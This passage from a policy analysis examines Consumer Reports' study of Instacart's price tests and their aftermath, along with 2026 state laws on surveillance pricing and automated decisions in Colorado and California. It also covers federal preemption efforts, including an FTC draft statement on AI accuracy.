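The tests may not have cost shoppers even $350, because the lowest price may have been a temporary discount. At the Seattle Safeway, 62 percent of shoppers saw Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest of four prices, and 8 percent saw them at $3.99. If $4.89 was the normal price, the test made the crackers about 16 cents cheaper on average. In North Canton, the low prices may have been the normal ones, and the test would then have made groceries more expensive. Without the pre-test prices, nobody outside Instacart and the retailers can work out the net effect.

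The estimate also assumes that the family buys all its groceries through Instacart, at stores that run tests all year, and that the prices of its other groceries vary as much as those in the test basket did. Instacart objected that CR had picked "a single, atypical basket" and extrapolated from short tests to a full year. It is right about the extrapolation. Its claim about the basket is harder to accept, since the researchers used five stores and the products included eggs, cereal, peanut butter, pasta and apples. Still, retailers may test popular products like these more than others.

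The effect on a family's yearly spending also depends on how often the software reassigned shoppers. In Saint Paul, nearly everyone fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices for every item. A shopper in a higher-priced group therefore tended to pay more across the basket. If Instacart reshuffled the groups often, the differences would mostly cancel out over a year. If it did not, a family that stayed in a higher-priced group could lose hundreds of dollars. The researchers saw each shopper's prices only once, so they could not tell how often the groups changed.

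So $1,200 is best read as an upper figure for an unlucky family that does all its shopping on Instacart. It also leaves out what may be the larger cost, which is that a retailer can charge everyone a higher price once it learns from a test that shoppers will tolerate it. Instacart says the tests also help retailers find where to cut prices, but it marketed Eversight partly by promising higher margins.

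### Instacart's other replies

Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price. Gardner and Gedye (2026) responded in *Same Cart Different Price*, a set of slides for a United Nations working group, that 92 percent of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. (Eric Gardner works for More Perfect Union.) Both statements can be true. If the standard price of Wheat Thins was $4.89, most of the Seattle shoppers saw that price, and 92 percent saw a price above the lowest. The 92 percent figure for baskets also comes from Seattle alone. House Oversight Democrats (2025) put the number of baskets there at 39, so the 8 percent who got the lowest total were three people.

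Instacart's claim that retailers control their own prices did not hold for Target. Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added an amount for its own costs, and that it had been testing how much to add. Two of the five stores in the study were Targets, so Instacart itself ran the experiments there. Its statement that only ten retail partners ran tests may be true, but it leaves out the tests at Target, which was not a partner.

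### Whether personal data set the prices

The study found no sign that personal data set the prices. The researchers compared average prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, then used regressions to consider several of these traits together. The differences between groups were small and not statistically meaningful. Fourteen people in the same conference room also saw different prices, so location did not explain the results either.

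This is what random assignment would produce, and Instacart says it assigned customers at random by product category and store location. But 193 people spread over five stores are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the researchers had no shopping histories for the Safeway volunteers. Kravitz told WNYC that nothing in the study suggested prices tailored to individuals, but that Eversight's patents left the question open. The patents describe sorting customers into "subpopulations" by traits such as age, income and household size. According to Gardner and Gedye, Instacart said the patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". That is plausible, since companies use patents to secure rights they may want, which makes a patent poor evidence of what a company does.

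Instacart said that food brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide which shoppers get promotional discounts. It considers this harmless because the data are used only to lower prices, but shoppers who don't get a discount still pay more than those who do.

Later accounts often missed these distinctions. Morgan (2026) wrote in *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing* that Eversight had inflated "grocery bills by as much as 23 percent" and linked the increases to users' shopping. The 23 percent figure applied to single items, and the study found no such link.

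### How the tests came to an end

CR published its findings on 9 December 2025 and, the same day, petitioned the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Instacart's pricing algorithms (Consumer Reports, 2025). Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the FTC, according to CR's *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*.

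On 17 December Godoy of Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the FTC had sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, a formal order for information. One source said the demand concerned Eversight. The FTC would not confirm an investigation but said it was "disturbed" by what it had read in the press. Instacart's shares fell about 10 percent in after-hours trading.

Instacart ended all item price tests on 22 December. Retailers had been able to run them since 2023, and Instacart cited the previous two weeks' reaction as its reason, so the investigation almost certainly caused the decision. It is harder to tell whether customers, the FTC or investors had the most influence. Kravitz partly credited timing and luck, because the story appeared while Americans were already angry about grocery prices.

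The tests on Target's prices stopped before publication, after the researchers had started asking questions. Instacart said only that it had been evaluating how to cover its costs. Instacart's $60 million settlement with the FTC on 18 December concerned delivery fees and subscriptions and was unrelated to the study.

The decision left some price differences in place. Retailers may still charge different prices at different stores, and Instacart told CR that it would still let retailers and brands test promotions and discounts. In pricing principles published in 2026, Instacart promised that customers shopping at the same store at the same time would see the same item prices and that it would never use personal information to set them, though personalised coupons would continue.

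In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart for information and said the company's disclosures about algorithmic pricing were hard to find. In March the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited CR's article in a request for documents on Instacart's algorithms, experiments and use of consumer data. The committee's senior Democrat had sent a similar request in December 2025.

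### Pricing laws in 2026

CR was already working on pricing bills before it tested Instacart. Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), a bill tracker that a Duke University student compiled with CR's technology policy team, counted 51 bills in 24 states by July 2025, up from 10 in all of 2024. Most dealt with software that helps landlords coordinate rents, and 13 dealt with surveillance pricing. CR sponsored one of those 13 in California and supported another in Colorado. The Colorado bill failed after industry opposition. California senators narrowed the other bill to grocery stores, and its author then postponed it until 2026.

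The study therefore came out when a campaign against surveillance pricing was already under way. Senator Ruben Gallego announced a federal bill against the practice on the day CR published, and a similar House bill dated from July. Inside Privacy's *State Lawmakers Introduce New Wave of Personalized Algorithmic Pricing Bills* (2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 40 bills on personalised pricing in early 2026, already more than in all of 2025. The Instacart story may have encouraged some of these bills, but the number was already rising.

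The connection is clearest in Maryland, where CR worked on a grocery pricing bill throughout its passage. Retailers said the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist, and its supporters responded by citing the reports about Instacart, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law*. Governor Wes Moore signed the bill in April 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. It was the first state law to restrict personalised pricing at grocery stores.

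Gedye said in a Consumer Reports statement that the law had "too many industry-friendly loopholes" and weak enforcement. *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a later survey by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, supports this criticism. The law bars large food shops and delivery services from using personal data to charge a particular consumer more, but legislators removed wording that would also have covered groups of consumers. It exempts many promotions and loyalty programmes. Companies get 45 days to correct a violation before the state can act, and shoppers cannot sue under the law.

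Maryland's law also would not have stopped the tests CR found, because it applies only when a seller uses personal data. The same is true of the consumer pricing laws that Connecticut and New Jersey passed in 2026, which take effect in 2027, and of a New York bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in early September. In August the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies may break the law if they don't tell customers how personal data affect a price, but it would not cover random tests either. Instacart's public promise may constrain the company more than these measures do, because breaking that promise could give the FTC grounds for a deception case.

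## Laws on automated decisions in Colorado and California

CR has also lobbied for state laws on automated decisions with serious consequences, such as whether someone gets a job or a home. In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to enact a broad law of this kind, but legislators replaced it with a much weaker one before it took effect. Similar bills in California failed in 2024 and 2026.

### Colorado's 2024 law

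Senate Bill 24-205 applied to any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. It required developers and deployers (the companies that use such systems on people) to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

Most of the other requirements specified what care involved. A developer had to tell deployers about the risks of discrimination and how it managed its data. If it learned that a system had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the state attorney general, according to Chambers' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*. A deployer had to adopt a risk management policy and complete an impact assessment, with yearly reviews in some cases. It also had to notify people before a decision. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to explain it, let them correct wrong data, and let them appeal to a human. Small businesses had an exemption.

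Consumer Reports (CR) praised Colorado Governor Jared Polis for signing the bill and immediately asked for changes. It objected to an exemption for AI that performs a "narrow procedural task", which the law did not define. A company might argue that screening out résumés or scoring college applicants is such a task. CR also feared that companies would hide evidence of discrimination by calling it a trade secret, and it wanted stronger enforcement. CR saw time to fix the law before it took effect in February 2026, though opponents could also use that time to weaken it.

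Gedye sat on the state's AI task force. In late 2024 CR and 12 other organisations, including unions and civil rights groups, sent a letter to the task force and legislators. In the letter, which Consumer Federation of America also published, the groups asked to keep the broad definition of covered systems, notices, impact assessments, explanations, human appeals and the attorney general's power to write rules. They also wanted to ban the sale or use of discriminatory systems outright, and to make companies test both whether a system works at all and whether it is biased. They wanted explanations to tell people what they could do differently, and they wanted consumers and local district attorneys to be able to sue.

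Although Consumer Reports supported the law, which included a duty of care, it recommended removing the "duty of care" wording from a similar Maryland bill, SB 936. A likely reason is that a company that followed good procedures could meet such a duty and escape liability even if its system discriminated. An outright ban on discrimination would not allow this.

### How Colorado replaced the law

Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the spring of 2025, although CR and its allies had given them a two-page defence of the law. Polis called a special session that August. Legislators moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 but did not rewrite it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

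In October 2025 Polis appointed an 18-member working group, following a recommendation from the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Its meetings were not fully public. The group agreed unanimously on a replacement in March 2026 (Woodruff, 2026, *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*).

In April, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the case that month. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to suspend enforcement before legislators took up the replacement. No court had ruled on whether the 2024 law was constitutional.

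Senate Bill 26-189 then passed in less than two weeks. The Senate vote was 34 to 1 and the House vote 57 to 6, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The case may have lost much of its purpose, because EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had signed the 2024 letter.)

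A coalition of labour and civic groups said it was "cautiously optimistic" about the replacement law. CR does not appear to have taken a public position on it, but the law can be compared with CR's earlier demands. The entries for the new law come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| CR's demand | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Yes, including the system's purpose | Yes, but a prominent public notice or link is enough |
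| Reasons for a refusal | The principal reasons | A description of the decision and the system's role |
| Steps that could improve the outcome | No | No |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Appeal to a human | Yes | Only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Testing for bias | Impact assessment by the deployer | No |
| Independent testing | No | No |
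| Right to sue under the law | No | No |

The new law resolved one of CR's complaints by limiting the exemption for "narrow procedural tasks" to those that neither generate a prediction about a person nor materially influence the decision. A company could hardly claim that exemption for a résumé screener. The law also covers simpler scoring software that the old definition of AI might have missed.

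Its definition of human review is more precise than anything in CR's 2025 position paper. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not simply default to the software's output. But the law never defines "commercially reasonable", so a company might argue that reviewing thousands of low-value, routine refusals is not commercially reasonable. Companies can also withhold trade secrets if they tell the consumer they are doing so.

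The loss of the duty of care is not necessarily a defeat for CR, given its advice to Maryland. However, CR wanted a ban on discriminatory systems, and Colorado relied on its existing anti-discrimination laws instead. The new law confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under those laws. It also voids contracts that make one company pay for another's discrimination.

Dropping impact assessments probably matters more. Discrimination often becomes visible only across many decisions, and a rejected applicant sees just one, so someone with a good claim under anti-discrimination law may never find the evidence for it.

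Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can act, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. In its 2025 paper, CR accepts enforcement by the attorney general alone if the state funds the work well. Colorado set aside only $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee to enforce a law that covers employers, landlords and lenders across the state.

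### California's two bills

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote both of the California bills that CR worked on. CR's first position on AB 2930, in 2024, was "support if amended". CR and its partners worried that a company could avoid the bill's requirements by having an employee rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. They also wanted fuller notices, independent auditors and adequate enforcement.

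Bauer-Kahan amended the bill to cover any tool capable of influencing the outcome, so having a person rubber-stamp the tool's output would no longer exempt it. She also added a fuller notice before the decision, an explanation afterwards and a right to correct personal information. The amended bill barred companies from using a tool once they had found a reasonable risk of discrimination. Consumer Reports cited these amendments when it switched to supporting the bill. It did not list independent auditors among the changes, and said the bill still needed strengthening.

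After AB 2930 failed, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018 in February 2025. By July, the bill was closer to CR's 2024 recommendations than anything Colorado had passed. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* (2025), which lists CR as a supporter, the bill would have required developers to evaluate their systems every year and hire independent auditors to check their compliance. Deployers whose decisions affected more than 6,000 people in three years would also have needed an outside audit. People could have opted out of automated decisions, received an explanation within five days, corrected their data and appealed. Several public authorities, but not consumers, could have sued violators.

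The Assembly passed the bill by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025 (California Senate Rules Committee, *AB 1018*, 2025). In September, Bauer-Kahan postponed it to allow more talks with Governor Gavin Newsom and more than 70 opponents (CalMatters, 2025). By then, the bill no longer included a general right to opt out.

In August 2026 legislators cut the bill much further. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), from the Orange County Business Council, describes how they removed the audits and impact assessments, limited most rights to people who had received an adverse outcome, and extended the five-day deadline to 30 days. The final text was evidently modeled on Colorado's new compromise law. It defines "adverse outcome" in almost the same words and gives enforcement to the attorney general alone, with a 60-day period to fix violations.

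AB 1018 was awaiting a final Senate vote on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026). The Senate did not vote before the two-year session ended, and the bill lapsed.

California did enact a narrower law on work, SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Newsom signed the bill, and Alajaji (2026) counts it among the year's victories for digital rights in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*.

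California's privacy agency had separately adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025. They go further than Colorado's law in requiring businesses to let consumers opt out. But they cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making, while AB 1018 would also have covered software that helps a human decide.

### What a rejected tenant could do

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment managed by a large company. The company buys a score from a tenant-screening firm, which has wrongly attached a stranger's eviction to her name. Her score is low, and the company turns her down.

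CR's proposals would give her advance notice, reasons specific enough to reveal the eviction, advice on improving her chances, and the right to correct the record and appeal the decision. Under the 2024 recommendations, she could also sue.

Colorado's 2024 law would have given a person turned down by a company's automated scoring system the principal reasons for the refusal and an appeal to a human, among other protections. It would also have required the company to assess the system for bias. However, it would not have let the person sue under the law or required anyone to tell them how to improve their chances.

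Under Colorado's 2026 law, the company can give the first notice through a prominent link near the application form. Within 30 days of the refusal, it must describe the decision and the part the score played in it. If she asks, she can also learn the system's name and developer, and the types and sources of data it used, such as court records. The company does not have to tell her that the eviction was decisive, so she would have to request her personal data, find the eviction there and work out that it was the problem. She could then correct the record, but has no right to a corrected score. Her best hope would be a human review, if the company accepts that one is commercially reasonable.

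The final version of AB 1018 would have helped her more. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026), she could have asked for any "key parameters that disproportionately affected the outcome", which should have exposed the eviction. If correcting it would have changed the result, the company would have had to reverse its decision where feasible. But the company could have taken 30 days to send the first explanation and another 30 business days to answer her request, so she might have waited ten weeks to learn what went wrong. A landlord with 25 or fewer employees would not have had to offer correction or appeal. Using an ordinary credit score would not by itself have triggered the bill's requirements.

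Federal credit-reporting law already lets her dispute errors in the screening firm's report. The state laws would mainly help her discover the error and challenge the landlord's decision as well as the firm's data. None of these laws requires a landlord to keep the flat empty while she pursues a dispute, so a correction is more likely to help with her next application.

### The case against these laws

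Polis signed Colorado's 2024 law with "reservations" about its potential "to tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market". The Orange County Business Council said compliance work and the threat of lawsuits could discourage companies, particularly small and midsize ones, from adopting AI. It also complained that companies would have to follow different rules in different states.

The cost argument is stronger against audits and impact assessments, which require expertise that a small employer is unlikely to have, than against a notice on a website. Legislators can exempt small firms, but then applicants to those firms lose protection, and CR's coalition had already complained that Colorado's exemptions left too many people unprotected.

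Lenders objected to AB 1018 on more practical grounds. They said that it duplicated federal law, which already makes them explain credit refusals, and that a right to appeal would require a kind of manual underwriting that mortgage lenders have not regularly used for nearly three decades. Later amendments addressed the duplication by letting lenders use their federal notices if these contained the required information, but kept the right to appeal. Appeals would be expensive for a lender with no staff to reconsider applications, but a borrower with an unusual case might need the right precisely because the lender has no such staff.

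Opponents also objected to how much the bills covered. The July 2025 version of AB 1018 listed 16 kinds of decision, including some about elections, mediation and internet access, but the final version listed seven. In Colorado, CR and its allies pointed out that the 2024 law applied only when AI was a substantial factor in a decision with a significant impact. This would exclude much everyday software, but companies could still disagree about what counts as "substantial". Businesses feared that vague wording would expose them to liability, while CR feared that companies would use it to escape liability.

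CR's broader reply was that bad systems currently harm people without their knowing it. Gedye said that consumers "shouldn't be guinea pigs" for technology companies. CR's examples of faulty hiring and medical software support her case for testing, but CR did not estimate what compliance would cost or how many wrong decisions it would prevent. The opponents gave no figures for their arguments either.

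The Orange County Business Council called the August 2026 amendments to AB 1018 "meaningful improvements" but stayed opposed because the bill still created a new state-specific framework. That objection would apply to almost any state law on automated decisions, so further amendments were unlikely to win the council's support.

### Preemption by the federal government

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would settle that objection by removing the state rules. In May 2025 House Republicans proposed, in a budget bill, to ban states from regulating AI or automated decision systems for ten years. Consumer Reports opposed the ban, which would have stopped states from enforcing existing laws as well as passing new ones. Gedye said Congress had long failed to protect consumers from new harms and would now prevent the states from doing so. Polis supported the ban, while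 Weiser joined the attorneys general who opposed it.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. President Trump then asked Congress to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). In January 2026 a coalition led by the conservative group Americans for Prosperity asked for a temporary ban. The group's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) argues that businesses need a single, predictable standard while Congress develops a national one.

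The administration also tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to what AI models produce. The agency published a draft policy statement on 1 July 2026, based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which CR also wants it to use against voice-cloning companies. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC reasoned that AI companies market their products as giving the best answer they can, so a company that secretly steers a model away from a correct answer may deceive its users.

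The FTC cited Colorado's 2024 law as an example of a state forcing companies to build bias into their models, and said that its 2026 replacement "poses many of the same concerns". The FTC objected that liability for discrimination under the new law pressures developers to alter their models' outputs. This objection is weak because the new law mostly requires notices and gives people a chance to contest decisions. Its liability section largely applies existing anti-discrimination law to decisions made with software, so if it creates improper pressure, the existing law already did. A developer could also avoid the alleged deception by disclosing that it had altered the outputs.

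The Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the statement, arguing that it exceeded the agency's legal powers. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, also had doubts. It told the FTC that consumers should be able to choose AI tools that put other goals ahead of factual accuracy, and that the agency should ask Congress to override state laws more broadly. CR does not appear to have commented on the draft.

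Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that opposes it, the draft would stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Colorado's new law mainly governs how companies use software to make decisions, so its notice and appeal rights might survive such a ban. The ban would be more likely to block the law's requirement that developers document their systems.

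Congress had not enacted a general ban on state AI laws by early December 2026. After the Senate vote in 2025, Consumer Reports said that Congress should not stop states from protecting their residents, "especially without offering any alternative protections". That wording leaves room for CR to accept a strong federal law, but does not specify how strong it would have to be.
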